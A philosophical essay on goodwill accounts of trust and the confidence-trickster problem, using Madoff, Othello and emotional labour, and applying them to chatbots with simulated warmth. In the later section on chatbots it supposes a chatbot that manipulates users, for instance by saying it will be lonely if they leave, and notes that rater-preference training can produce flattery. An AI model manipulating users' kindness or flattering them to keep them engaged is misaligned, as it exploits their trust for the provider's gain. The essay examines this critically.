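# Simulated warmth and the confidence trickster problem for trust in AI

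## Trust, reliance and goodwill

Trust is a way of depending on other people, and philosophers disagree about how it differs from depending on alarm clocks, bus timetables or the weather. One influential answer is that trusting someone means relying on their having some goodwill toward you, where goodwill is a motive that gives weight to another's good for that person's sake. A problem for this answer is the confidence trickster, who gains by exploiting another's goodwill or trust, usually by feigning goodwill. A skilled performance of care can win the same trust as real care. Anyone who defends a goodwill account therefore has to explain how real care differs from performed care, and how the person receiving it could find out which it is.

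The confidence trickster problem is older than chatbots, but it applies readily to them. Many AI systems now talk in a friendly, caring or sympathetic way. Here, "simulated warmth" means that behaviour, and the term leaves open what, if anything, lies behind it. The provider (the company that trains or sells the system) earns money from its use, and the training may have rewarded something other than the user's good. Whether the user is in the same position as a trickster's victim depends a good deal on what trust is.

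### Relying without trusting

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy. She thought people notice trust, like air, only when it becomes scarce or polluted. They sleep on trains next to strangers and follow strangers' directions in foreign cities, usually without noticing that they are trusting anyone.

She makes trust easier to see by describing its loss. Suppose somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. The neighbours may go on shopping there, anxiously, because they have nowhere else to buy food. They still rely on the shop, though they have stopped trusting. The shops then hire security guards. A customer can reason that fear of the guards will deter poisoners, and can plan dinner on that basis. But the customer is relying on other people's fear, and people who are afraid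 may still wish the customer harm.

Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours relied on him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and a little cross. But he did not keep those hours for their sake, and he would not have wronged them by staying in bed.

Baier draws from these cases a test for distinguishing trust from mere reliance. You are disappointed when something you merely relied on fails to happen, but if someone you trusted fails you, that person may have betrayed you, or at least let you down. She notes that comedians, advertisers and blackmailers all depend on how other people will react, but an audience that doesn't laugh has not betrayed the comedian.

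Mere reliance is planning on something happening without being open to betrayal if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites the philosopher Richard Holton, for whom relying on an event means planning on the supposition that it will occur, even if you doubt it will. For example, you can rely on a rope you doubt will hold because it's the only one you have.

Two cases in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) show that the difference between trust and reliance has little to do with how good your evidence is. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and he plans to burgle it while she is out. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, takes a new flare-up to the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. Stan's prediction might well be more accurate than Brendan's. But Brendan would have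 a complaint against his doctor if the doctor dismissed his concerns, while Stan would have none against Jane if she stayed home with a cold.

The test is whether a feeling of betrayal would be *fitting*, not whether anyone has it, since people sometimes swear at their cars as if betrayed. Even between humans, the test may not work for every case of trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting some misuse, hoping the gesture will encourage more responsible behaviour. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a likely exception, because parents who suspected this might happen are probably more disappointed than betrayed when the car is misused.

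### Accepted vulnerability

For Baier, a failure counts as betrayal when the truster was relying on the other person's goodwill, rather than on their habits, their fear, or some motive unrelated to the truster. She therefore defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a simple lack of goodwill.

The ill will has to be possible, because if the other person had no power to hurt you, you'd have nothing to trust them with. It must also be unexpected, which is why shoppers who keep buying from the poisoned shelves are no longer trusting. People can accept the vulnerability without deciding to, or even being aware of it. Infants trust their parents, and adults often discover that they trusted someone only after it has gone wrong. Her definition includes a mere lack of goodwill, so it also covers the person who harms you through not caring. Indifference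 is more relevant than malice to much of what comes later, since few people suspect a software company of wishing its customers harm.

She calls this a first approximation and then builds on it. When you trust someone, you let them look after something you care about and leave them some discretion about how. This discretion is unavoidable. In her example, a householder has to let the plumber choose how to clear the drains, because anyone who could list every acceptable method would already be a competent plumber. Goodwill alone doesn't make a person trustworthy with that discretion. A babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has exceeded his job, even if he means it kindly.

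Discretion also makes it easier for a trusted person to hide wrongdoing. A plumber or surgeon who has acted carelessly, or against your interests, can present the result as an honest attempt that went badly, and so keep your trust and the chance to hurt you again. That is why Baier locates the special danger of trust in harm the truster has not yet noticed and in disguised ill will. The risk of being tricked is therefore part of trust from the start, and people can't remove it just by withholding discretion, because discretion is what makes trusting others useful.

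An example from Baier's two lectures, *Trust* (1991), suggests that no amount of dependability makes up for missing goodwill. A man's bank has a standing order to send the same flowers every year on a certain birthday. The flowers will come unless the bank collapses, but it would still be a slightly sour joke for the recipient to say "I can trust him to remember my birthday."

Baier makes the same point with a John Updike story. A father coaxes his three-year-old son into jumping off the side of a swimming pool, fails to catch him and has to pull him out, and the boy's mother slaps the father's face. The boy grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother. Yet his mother is the more dependable parent, since she would attack anyone who endangered her child as reliably as a "well-programmed robot". But the father had shown affection and made a mistake, and on Baier's view people can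 forgive incompetence in someone who means them well. Trusting someone involves giving them the benefit of the doubt when they surprise you.

This reading of the story is persuasive, but it also explains why the boy might trust a trickster. His trust is based on the affection he has seen, and a trickster would take care to show him affection.

### Being moved by being counted on

Karen Jones took up the goodwill account in 1996 and added a second condition. For Jones, trusting someone means being optimistic about her goodwill and expecting that, if the need arises, she will respond well and directly to "the thought that you are counting on her" (quoted in Hatherley).

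The addition is meant to fill two gaps in the simpler account. First, people sometimes find trust unwelcome. If an acquaintance starts treating you as a confidant and you wish they wouldn't, you can hardly object to their thinking well of your goodwill, so you must be objecting to their counting on you. Second, you can regard someone as reliably benevolent without trusting her. You might think a colleague is kind to everyone and still never rely on her for anything.

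Jones's condition takes the particular relationship into account. If a friend has agreed to drive you home from hospital, you expect her to give weight to the fact that you'd be stranded without her, even if something more amusing comes up. A general fondness for humanity might not be enough to make her come.

The attitude in question is optimism, which Jones takes to be a feeling about the other person, distinct from a belief that they will do what they are trusted to do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, on her view you can trust a neighbour to return your garden tools whether or not you believe they will. Other philosophers think trust requires that belief, and they have a fair point, because without it trust is hard to tell from wishful thinking. If Jones is right, however, someone could come to trust another person because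 of how that person makes them feel, with little weighing of evidence.

### Narrow and broad goodwill

All of this depends on goodwill, which neither philosopher defined very precisely. The word must cover more than friendly feeling, since patients trust surgeons who have barely met them and travellers trust strangers who will soon forget them. In 1996 Jones therefore read it broadly, so that general benevolence, honesty or conscientiousness could also ground goodwill.

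By 2012 she had decided that the broad reading was no better. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she wrote that goodwill, when read so broadly, becomes "a meaningless catchall that merely reports the presence of some positive motive". That motive may not even be directed at the truster. An accountant who takes pride in tidy books will do your tax return well but might not care about you. If that counts as goodwill, then defining trust as reliance on goodwill explains very little.

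*From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of the argument she published that year, drops goodwill as a separate requirement. On the new view, a person is trustworthy if they are competent and ready to treat "he's counting on me" as a compelling reason to act. That readiness may come from friendship or, in a doctor's case, from conscientiousness.

Fear can't make someone respond to the mere fact that you are counting on them. A frightened person carefully tracks what you expect, but only to predict when you might retaliate. If you could no longer retaliate, your dependence on them would make no difference to what they do. Jones allows that someone who does respond to being counted on shows some goodwill by doing so. She thinks the mistake was to look for goodwill as something further behind the response.

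Her objection is a good one, and any use of the word "goodwill" has to answer it. The definition at the start, a motive that gives weight to another's good for that person's sake, is meant to fall between her two readings. A doctor can have that motive toward a patient she finds tiresome, so it doesn't require friendly feeling. The proud accountant lacks it, because the client's good is no part of his motive. The drawback is that some people whom almost anyone would call trustworthy, such as the official who follows the rules to the letter and feels nothing either way, don't act from goodwill under this definition.

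Many philosophers would say that this consequence shows that the whole approach is wrong. Katherine Hawley, for instance, held that trusting people means relying on them to meet their commitments, whatever their motive, and Margaret Urban Walker grounds trust in what we hold others responsible for doing. The question here is what follows if goodwill does matter.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Jones wrote in a 1996 article, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her reason is that only something with a will can have goodwill. Her examples of artificial agents are firms and government bodies, not AI systems. Baier likewise counts firms and nations among the "persons" one can trust. On either account, it might make sense for a chatbot's user to trust the provider, even if it makes no sense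 to trust the software.

Hatherley applies the reasoning to medical AI, arguing that these systems have no motives at all and hence no goodwill, so patients and doctors can rely on them but cannot trust them. Hatherley asserts the premise about motives more than defends it, and the examples are systems for diagnosis and prognosis, which do not express concern for the patient.

More recently, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, apply the example of Kant's neighbours to current AI and are more careful on this point. They hold that trust is one way of treating something as a person, and they take no position on whether an AI system could be one. They observe that developers are split. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models discusses Claude much as one would discuss a person, while Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" depends for its safety on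 having no agency. For a system of Bengio's kind, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues recommend speaking of reliability, as one would with a calculator.

People can still trust machines, because trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever is trusted. Someone can rely on goodwill that isn't there, as a confidence trickster's victims do.

### How a chatbot gets its manner

A chatbot's warm tone can be traced fairly clearly to how developers build it. They begin with a language model, a very large network of adjustable numbers that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each fragment that might come next. They run the network over an enormous body of writing, and at each step an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. The writing includes condolence letters, advice columns and love stories,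 along with repair manuals and sales patter. The resulting model can continue a text in any of these styles but has no settled style yet.

The developers then train it to answer questions and hold a conversation, often starting with sample dialogues in the style they want. Next, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one, or another model does so using written criteria. Commonly, the developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Whatever raises the score becomes more common, whether it is accuracy, brevity or a sympathetic opening line. The procedure records which answer the rater preferred but usually not why, which is one way that training can produce flattery.

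Finally, the company that deploys the model writes instructions that come before the conversation, usually where the user doesn't see them. A bank might ask for short, polite answers about accounts. The maker of a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant, might specify a name, a life story and an affectionate way of talking. Both products can run on the same model, and the app's maker may have had no part in its original training.

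## The confidence trickster in the theory of trust

The confidence trickster plays two different roles in philosophers' work on trust. Baier remarked that trust is always an invitation to confidence tricksters and terrorists, because people who trust leave an opening for anyone willing to abuse it. Her trickster is the person being trusted. Richard Holton, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), described a trickster who relies on others and can, in the words quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "rely on your goodwill without trusting you". The encyclopedia attaches Baier's phrase to Holton's case, so a reader could easily mistake the two for one objection.

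The confidence trickster raises two separate problems for the theory of trust. Holton's problem is whether relying on someone's goodwill is enough for trust. The victim's problem is how anyone can be justified in trusting when a fraud can look just like a friend. A single swindle often involves both, because the swindler relies on the victim's kindness while the victim relies on the swindler's.

### Relying on goodwill without trusting

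In *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012), Cogley works through Holton's problem using the example of Bernie Madoff, who for years ran the world's largest Ponzi scheme. Madoff paid earlier investors very high returns with newer investors' money, and the scheme collapsed when he ran out of new investors. Cogley imagines Madoff telling a prospective investor that he has a great opportunity and has raised most of the capital, but that the deal will fall through without her money. He pleads with her on behalf of himself and the other investors, because he has found that people are more likely to say yes if they think they'd be helping him.

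The argument against the goodwill account then goes like this:

1. On the goodwill account, you trust someone to do something if you rely on their goodwill toward you to get it done.
2. Madoff relies on the investor's goodwill toward him to get her money.
3. If you trust someone to do something and they choose not to, without a good excuse, it is fitting for you to feel betrayed.
4. If the investor simply chose to keep her money, it would not be fitting for Madoff to feel betrayed.
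5. So Madoff does not trust her (from 3 and 4).
6. So relying on goodwill is not enough for trust (from 2 and 5), and the goodwill account in step 1 is false.

The argument needs only one swindle that relies on the victim's kindness, and Cogley has constructed this one to do so. That answers the objection to the second premise that Madoff really relies on her greed, as many swindlers surely do. The fourth premise is hard to deny. Cogley expects Madoff to shrug and look for his next victim, and we'd think him unreasonable if he raged about her treachery instead.

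Baier's fuller definition of trust as accepted vulnerability doesn't obviously exclude the confidence trickster. Madoff's investor could go to the police. He accepts that risk and doesn't expect her to do it, so he seems to fit this definition too.

Jones's extra condition does not exclude the trickster either. Madoff expects the investor to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, and has designed his pitch around that expectation. Hieronymi (2008) also points out, in a footnote to *The Reasons of Trust*, that a trickster could have all the optimism and expectation that Jones asks for.

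Cogley first tries to repair Jones's account by replacing optimism with belief. His example is Elizabeth Edwards, whose husband John, an American politician, had an affair. She might decide not to check up on him while he travels because she believes his promises, or she might doubt them but decide not to check because worrying makes it harder to put on a brave face for the children. Cogley thinks she trusts him only if she believes him. This seems right, but it makes Holton's problem slightly worse, since an experienced swindler may be very sure of his victim's kindness.

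The argument shows that relying on goodwill isn't *sufficient* for trust, but such reliance may still be necessary. A defender of the goodwill account can therefore accept the conclusion and look for a further condition that Madoff doesn't meet.

### A readiness to feel betrayed

Holton's own answer is that trust is reliance from the participant stance, an idea that comes from P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson pointed out that we feel resentment, gratitude and hurt toward people because we hold them responsible for what they do, and that these feelings make no sense toward objects. Taking the participant stance toward someone means treating them as a person toward whom such feelings make sense. When you trust someone, this includes being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down.

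This correctly implies that Madoff relies on the investor without trusting her. He plans on getting her money, but he has no readiness to feel betrayed if she refuses.

Cogley complains that Holton's answer doesn't explain much, because it links trust to a readiness to feel betrayed without explaining why betrayal is the fitting response when trust fails. The complaint is a little unfair, since Holton had not promised a full analysis of trust, as Cogley acknowledges, but it does point to a real difficulty. A touchier Madoff might feel betrayed by every refusal. He would have the readiness to feel betrayed, yet an investor who turned him down would have done nothing more to him than she did to the Madoff who shrugs.

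In *Betraying Trust*, O'Neil (2017) distinguishes two effects of trust. It makes people ready to feel betrayed, and it also makes it possible for someone to betray them. Describing the truster's state of mind can explain the feeling, but O'Neil argues that explaining the betrayal also requires saying what the other person was obliged to do.

The stance also seems to cover too much. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her partner comes to rely on her to make dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible adult throughout, but he knows she'd hate dinner to become a matter of trust between them, and he needn't feel betrayed if she doesn't cook.

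### Other people's reasons

Hieronymi agrees with Holton that trust is reliance from the participant stance, and tries to explain what that stance involves. In her example, a friend accused of an important mistake at work says she didn't make it. Your friend wants you to believe *her*, but if you believe her because her statements are usually accurate, you're treating her like "a good thermometer", an image Hieronymi credits to the philosopher Richard Moran. A thermometer that misleads you hasn't betrayed you.

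It isn't enough to add that you think she is trustworthy. A trickster might think so too, and use her trustworthiness as more evidence about what she'll do.

Hieronymi's suggestion starts from how people think about their own future. Suppose you intend to go to a lecture at noon tomorrow. You expect to be there, and your reasons for going (the topic looks interesting, the speaker is a friend) support that expectation, together with an assumption that you'll do what you have most reason to do. A stranger might predict your attendance from your intention, but you don't, because you can always change your mind. When you trust someone, Hieronymi proposes, you let *their* reasons support your expectation of what they'll do in a similar way, while assuming that they are competent and mean well. The most important of those reasons is that you are counting on them.

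Madoff seems to fail this test. He studies the investor's reasons much as the burglar in Hatherley's example studied Jane's working hours.

Cogley is not persuaded. When he reaches a four-way stop first, he relies on the other drivers to let him go, and if he thinks about why they would, he thinks of their desire to avoid accidents and fines. If a driver pulled out in front of him, he would be angry, but she wouldn't have betrayed him. He argues that this would be true even if the city had hired him to interview drivers and she had told him earlier that day why she obeys the rules. Likewise, Madoff might know that his investor enjoys supporting other people's plans, has a soft spot for friends of friends, and is careful with money but takes the occasional risk. Even if she had told him all this herself, he would have no grounds for feeling betrayed if she said no.

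The driving cases leave out part of Hieronymi's proposal. For her, the central reason is the one the other person has *because you are counting on them*, and fear of a fine is not such a reason. When Cogley's Madoff considers the investor's likes and weaknesses, he is using them as evidence, and Hieronymi already denies that this is trust.

She could also reply that Madoff can't be moved by most of the investor's reasons as he would be by his own, because he knows they are bad. The investor thinks the investment is sound and is impressed by his list of clients, but he knows that there is no investment and that he is cheating those clients. He can therefore predict what she will conclude without being able to conclude it himself.

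This reply is incomplete, because one of the investor's reasons is that Madoff is counting on her, and that is true. To exclude him on that point, Hieronymi would have to explain what it means for someone's reasons to support your belief "directly", and she admits she hasn't analysed that word. Cogley is therefore right that the participant stance hasn't yet solved Holton's problem, although his examples are weaker objections to that stance than he thinks.

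### Entitlement to goodwill

Cogley's own answer starts from the feeling of betrayal. People who feel betrayed may be angry, sad or disgusted, and so may people who are merely disappointed, sometimes just as intensely. The difference, he argues, is that people who feel betrayed are upset at the breach of an important relationship. That is why it would be odd to say that Elizabeth Edwards was disappointed by her husband's affair.

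In relationships like friendship, marriage and parenthood, people expect goodwill from each other and have a claim to it. That is why someone whose friend has treated them badly can say "Aren't we friends?" as a reproach. Cogley concludes that trusting someone involves two beliefs. The first is that you can count on her goodwill and competence because she'll be moved by your counting on her. The second is that you are entitled to her goodwill because of your relationship.

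Madoff has only the first belief. He presents himself as a friend, but he knows that the friendship is a pretence and that she doesn't owe him the goodwill he is relying on.

An example of O'Neil's supports part of this. Andy leaves for a conference, counting on Sara to feed his lab mice because he expects her to care enough about him to do it. She never encouraged him to think so, and looking after the mice isn't her job. If she finds out, she may have to do something, such as warn him or find someone else to feed them, but so might anyone in a position to help. Andy's expectation of her affection doesn't give him a claim to it. If that is right, Madoff's expectation of his investor's goodwill doesn't give him a claim to it either, however confident he is.

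But some swindlers do feel entitled. Cogley's definition requires only that the truster *believe* he has a claim. Cogley accepts that a man who cheats on his partner while trusting the partner to be faithful really does trust, though unreasonably. Suppose a man persuades his aunt to put her savings into a company that doesn't exist. He sincerely thinks that relatives ought to help one another, so he believes he is entitled to her goodwill, and he believes that his need will move her. Cogley's definition seems to imply that he trusts his victim.

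As I see the logic, this doesn't defeat Cogley. Holton's counterexample depends on a trickster who clearly doesn't trust, and the nephew isn't clearly like that. If his aunt refused and he left feeling hurt, Cogley could treat him like the unfaithful partner and call his trust real but unreasonable.

Cogley could also reply by pointing to the nephew's lie. The nephew thinks his aunt owes help to a relative in need, but he relies on her response to a company he invented. If he were relying on what she owes him, he could have asked for it openly. Cogley could require that the goodwill someone relies on be the same goodwill they think they have a claim to. His definition doesn't include this requirement, so it excludes Madoff only because Madoff knows he is a fraud.

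A more serious objection is that trust often extends to things people don't owe each other. *Demoralising Trust* gives the example of two close friends, Andrea and Ben, whose tastes and interests change while Andrea is abroad for a year. Ben tries to keep the friendship going after she returns, but it fades. Andrea had trusted him to go on being her friend, and he has disappointed that trust without wronging her. He may have owed her time and care while they were friends, but he never owed her the friendship itself. If so, people can trust without thinking they are entitled to what they hope for.

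*Demoralising Trust* proposes instead that you trust someone when you expect them to act on a commitment that you share. For example, a parent and a babysitter are both committed to the child's good. Madoff and his investor may both value financial security, but he is not committed to *hers*. You must also think that the act you rely on serves the shared commitment. This condition deals with the case of a political activist who believes in the cause but exploits a comrade's devotion to it for selfish ends.

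This account works well if the investor is thinking about her own savings, but in Holton's case her goodwill is directed at the trickster. Suppose she writes the cheque mainly to help Madoff. Madoff shares her commitment to helping him, and he relies on her cheque, which he thinks will serve that commitment. The account therefore seems to count him as trusting her after all.

Cogley's requirement of a belief in entitlement handles that version better, even if it is too demanding to apply to all trust. Either way, Holton's problem gives a goodwill theorist reason to add something to the definition of trust, but not to remove goodwill from it.

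### When the victim does the trusting

The investor trusts Madoff on every one of these accounts. She relies on his goodwill and doesn't expect him to harm her. She is ready to feel betrayed, and she believes his word because it is his. She thinks he is her friend and therefore owes her honesty. She also assumes that they are both committed to keeping her money safe. Madoff worked hard to produce this attitude. According to a newspaper profile that Cogley quotes, he entertained clients on his 55-foot fishing boat, *Bull*, and used his support for a Manhattan theatre and the Special Olympics to widen his circle.

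Feigned goodwill is therefore not a counterexample to the goodwill account of trust. A definition that implied Madoff's clients didn't trust him would be much worse, since it couldn't explain how he betrayed them.

The trickster does threaten the victim's justification for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is rational (because it rests on good evidence, for example), from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. Madoff's clients' trust in him was not well-grounded. Whether it was justified is harder to say, because a client might have had years of payments and an apparently real friendship as evidence.

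Baier thought that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. A skilled trickster makes sure his victims can meet this second, weaker condition by hiding the grounds for suspicion. Hieronymi raises a similar possibility, that people may need no positive reason to think others trustworthy, only the absence of reasons against it. Both views imply that the victim of a good enough fraud can trust reasonably.

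That is probably right as a judgement about blame, but it is little help to someone still deciding whether to invest. Either a friend or a swindler might invite her onto his boat, so she can't learn much from the invitation about which of them she has met.

The victim's problem also refutes any account on which the appearance of goodwill is enough to make someone trustworthy. Such an account implies that Madoff was trustworthy until his scheme collapsed, and that if a client died before then, her trust in him was well placed. Few philosophers would accept this if it were stated so plainly. But some accounts that require more than the appearance of goodwill still have trouble with cases where a person behaves well for the wrong reason.

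According to the political scientist Russell Hardin, trustworthy people take your interests into account because they want their relationship with you to continue. Madoff badly wanted his relationships with clients to continue, so he had a reason to look after any interests they would notice him neglecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. The women may never find out, but they wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew why he had hired them.

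Hawley holds that people are trustworthy in some respect if they act in line with their commitments, whatever their motive. Madoff was clearly untrustworthy by this standard, because he promised to invest the money and didn't. A swindler who has so far kept every small promise, so that someone will eventually hand him a large sum, is a harder case for this view. Hawley could say that he is trustworthy about the small promises. A goodwill theorist would say that he isn't trustworthy at all, but then has to explain what real goodwill is, beyond a good record.

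Baier proposed a test for whether a trust relationship is morally decent, and it covers both the trickster's reliance and the victim's. The relationship is bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about this reliance. Love and professional pride usually survive that knowledge, and may even grow stronger, but gullibility and ignorance usually don't. Madoff's arrangement fails the test because his investor would stop being kind to him and believing him once she learned what he was using her kindness and belief for. Baier allowed that people vary, and that some would stay generous even after learning that others were counting on their generosity.

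Unfortunately, the victim can't apply the test while the fraud is working, because she doesn't know what the trickster is relying on.

### Othello and Iago

Trust can also change how people read evidence. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, the general Othello trusts his ensign Iago, who secretly hates him and sets out to convince him that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful. Early in the play, Iago remarks that Othello "thinks men honest that but seem to be so".

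Jones used *Othello* to argue that trust is partly an emotional attitude. Othello can't see the danger from Iago, though it would be obvious to someone less biased in Iago's favour. She wrote, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the optimism involved in trust "restricts the inferences we will make" about what the other person is likely to do. Cogley replies that an ordinary belief could have the same effect. He cites the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers who rated a soldier highly on one trait tended to rate him highly on others. The disagreement matters for the theory of trust, but the victim is in much the same position whether Jones or Cogley is right.

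In *Othello*, Iago sees Cassio leaving Desdemona and mutters that he doesn't like it. When Othello asks what he said, Iago answers that it was nothing. He keeps hinting and holding back. In *Conversational Perversions, Implicature and Sham Cancelling in Othello*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne analyse Iago's manipulation as conversation designed to prevent the mutual understanding that successful communication involves.

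Othello knows that hesitation can be an act. He says that such pauses are "tricks of custom" in a disloyal man but come from the heart in a just one. Because he already thinks Iago is honest, he takes Iago's pauses for scruples, and they make him afraid about Desdemona when they could have made him doubt Iago.

Othello does ask for proof, but he asks Iago for it. Iago has a handkerchief that Othello gave Desdemona, and he plants it with Cassio. Later, Desdemona's attendant Emilia swears that her mistress is innocent, and Othello does not believe her. By then his trust in Iago has made him distrust people who are telling the truth.

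Othello's trust in Iago looks fairly well justified at the start. Iago had been his companion in arms and, as far as Othello knew, had just proved his loyalty over the marriage. Other characters call Iago honest too. Bradley (1905), in *Shakespearean Tragedy*, held that Othello's confidence was misplaced but "no sign of stupidity". His trust becomes harder to defend as he lets it determine what he counts as evidence.

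### The two problems in a chatbot

Both problems can arise with a chatbot. If it tells a user that it cares about her and she believes it, her trust may be as real as that of Madoff's clients, and the question is whether she has good reason for it. She may also read later signs as Othello did, taking a hesitant or apologetic reply as evidence of a conscience because she already thinks the system is kind. Holton's problem arises when a chatbot exploits the user's kindness, for instance by saying it will be lonely if she leaves. *Demoralising Trust* describes a similar case between people, in which someone gets a soft-hearted colleague to cover for an inexcusable absence by saying that they could lose their job. They are counting on the colleague's good nature without trusting the colleague. It is doubtful whether a chatbot counts on anything in this sense, but its provider could, if it knew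 that such appeals kept people talking and left them in the product. A user who closed the app anyway would slightly reduce engagement (how long, how often and how much people use the product), but she would not have betrayed the provider.

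## What separates goodwill from a performance of it

One of Bernie Madoff's investors had seen his boat, his charity work and years of regular payments. An honest adviser who liked her could have shown her the same things, so the difference between the two men must lie in something other than their visible conduct. It might be what each man feels, his motive for treating her as he does, what he would do if looking after her were no longer profitable, or a commitment she can hold him to.

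### Smiling like you mean it

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild sat in on a training session for flight attendants at Delta Airlines, where a pilot told the recruits to "smile like you really mean it". She knew from months of talking to flight attendants that fear, boredom or resentment might lie under the smile, as well as a real eagerness to serve. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), she used the term "emotional labour" for managing one's feelings in return for a wage.

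People can do this labour in two ways. In surface acting, as Scambler explains in *Sociological Theorists*, they consciously change how they appear to others by controlling their body language. In deep acting, they try to change the feeling itself. The University of California Press, which publishes the book, describes this as trying to induce or suppress emotions such as love, envy and anger. An attendant who is surface acting puts on a smile for a rude passenger, while one who is deep acting might tell herself that he is terrified of flying until she feels sorry for him.

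If feeling is what makes goodwill real, the deep actor has goodwill and the surface actor only performs it. Many people would agree, including some of the performers. Hochschild found that workers who tried to protect themselves by offering only a surface display still suffered from feeling "false". Feelings also tend to come with motives. Masotti notes in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that researchers generally understand compassion to include some motivation to relieve the other person's suffering.

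A nurse at the end of a double shift feels nothing except a wish to sit down. She warms her hands before touching a frightened patient, explains the procedure twice and makes a small joke, and the patient takes her for a cheerful person. She is surface acting as much as any flight attendant. But she warmed her hands because cold ones would have been unpleasant for him, so she was giving weight to his good for his own sake.

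Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a "friend of humanity" whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for others, but who makes himself help them anyway. Kant thinks the man's help has real moral worth only now, because before this he was following a pleasant inclination. That judgement is severe, but even someone who rejects it can see that the man's help is no fraud. Kant also distinguishes love that lies in the will from love that consists in feeling, and points out that only the first can be a duty, since people can decide to help but can't feel sympathy on command.

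A person can also have warm feelings for someone without goodwill, or without enough of it. Suppose a trickster grows fond of the widow he is robbing. He looks forward to their lunches and worries about her cough, but still takes her savings on the day he planned to. His fondness is real, but she would be right to find little comfort in it. If feeling were the criterion for goodwill, he would have more of it toward her than the tired nurse has toward her patient.

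Looking for the feeling behind the conduct therefore confuses two things that a person can fake. The nurse is faking cheerfulness, partly out of goodwill. The trickster is faking concern for the widow's savings, even though he enjoys her company.

### Two shopkeepers

A better way to sort these cases is by motive, and in particular by whether your good is among the agent's reasons for treating you well.

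Kant's best-known example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. His customers get honest service, but a prudent shopkeeper with plenty of trade would do this anyway because it is to his advantage, and Kant sees no reason to suppose that this one also loves his customers. Kant worries that the agreement between such conduct and morality is "contingent and precarious", because a non-moral motive will sometimes lead people to do the right thing but more often to do something else.

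Kant wanted the shopkeeper to act from duty, which is not quite goodwill in the sense used here. A shopkeeper who kept fair prices only out of respect for a rule, without any thought for his customers, would satisfy Kant but resemble the official who follows the rules to the letter. The tired nurse is different if she sees her duty as making *this patient* comfortable, because then his good is part of her reason.

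Baier also describes a shopkeeper, who is harder to classify. After the poisonings, his customers can rely on his concern for profit to make him take precautions. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, "at least as long as" this doesn't get in the way of his profits. If two suppliers charged the same, he would choose the more careful one for his customers' sake, while a man who cared only about money might toss a coin. But he might switch to the less careful one to save a penny a jar.

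Suppose that throwing out a doubtful batch of jars would cost the shopkeeper £200 and would spare his customers harm that they'd have paid £1,000 to avoid. We can treat his goodwill as a weight, *w*, that he gives to a pound's worth of their good compared with a pound of his own money. With nothing else at stake, he throws the jars out if 1,000 × *w* is more than 200, which means *w* must be above 0.2. Now suppose he also expects to lose £500 in trade if he sells the jars and people fall ill. He will throw them out even if *w* is zero, since losing £200 is better than losing £500. His customers can therefore learn about his goodwill from seeing him throw the jars out only in the first situation.

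On this picture, Baier's shopkeeper has a *w* barely above zero. Whether to call that goodwill is partly a matter of words, but it would be unwise to depend on it for anything that costs him money. Even real goodwill can be outweighed by other motives. The fond trickster's *w* may be much higher, enough to make him drive the widow to hospital at midnight, but still too low to make him give up her savings.

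The motive criterion also gives sensible results for people who are paid to be kind. According to the University of California Press, a flight attendant's job is to deliver a service and also to create further demand for it. The airline therefore wants her smile for commercial reasons, but she may have other reasons too. A nanny from the Philippines who is paid to look after a Los Angeles family's child may become deeply attached to the child, and Hochschild counts forming that attachment as part of the labour. The wage explains why the nanny took the job, but it needn't be her reason for getting up when the child cries.

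Motives are hard to judge because other people can't see them. They also come mixed, and a person may be mistaken about which one explains his behavior. A shopkeeper who likes his customers and also profits from honesty could be sincere but wrong when he says he keeps fair prices because he likes his customers.

Some motives also look like goodwill but aim at something else. Gold (2014), in *Trustworthiness and Motivations*, takes an example from George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*. Tom and Maggie Tulliver are sharing a jam puff that Tom has cut unevenly, and Maggie urges him to take the better piece. Eliot remarks that Maggie cared less about Tom's enjoying it than about his being pleased with her. Maggie pays close attention to Tom's reactions and gives something up, but she does so to win his approval. If she could have won it by praising his cutting and keeping the better piece, she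 might have done that.

### Wanting the relationship to last

Some philosophers think a self-interested motive can be enough to make someone trustworthy. The best-known version of this view is Russell Hardin's, under which Madoff came uncomfortably close to being trustworthy. In a passage that InterPARES Trust reproduces, Hardin says that people who want a relationship to last "encapsulate" the other person's interests in their own. A village mechanic who wants your business for the next twenty years has a reason to fix your brakes properly, even if the two of you aren't fond of each other.

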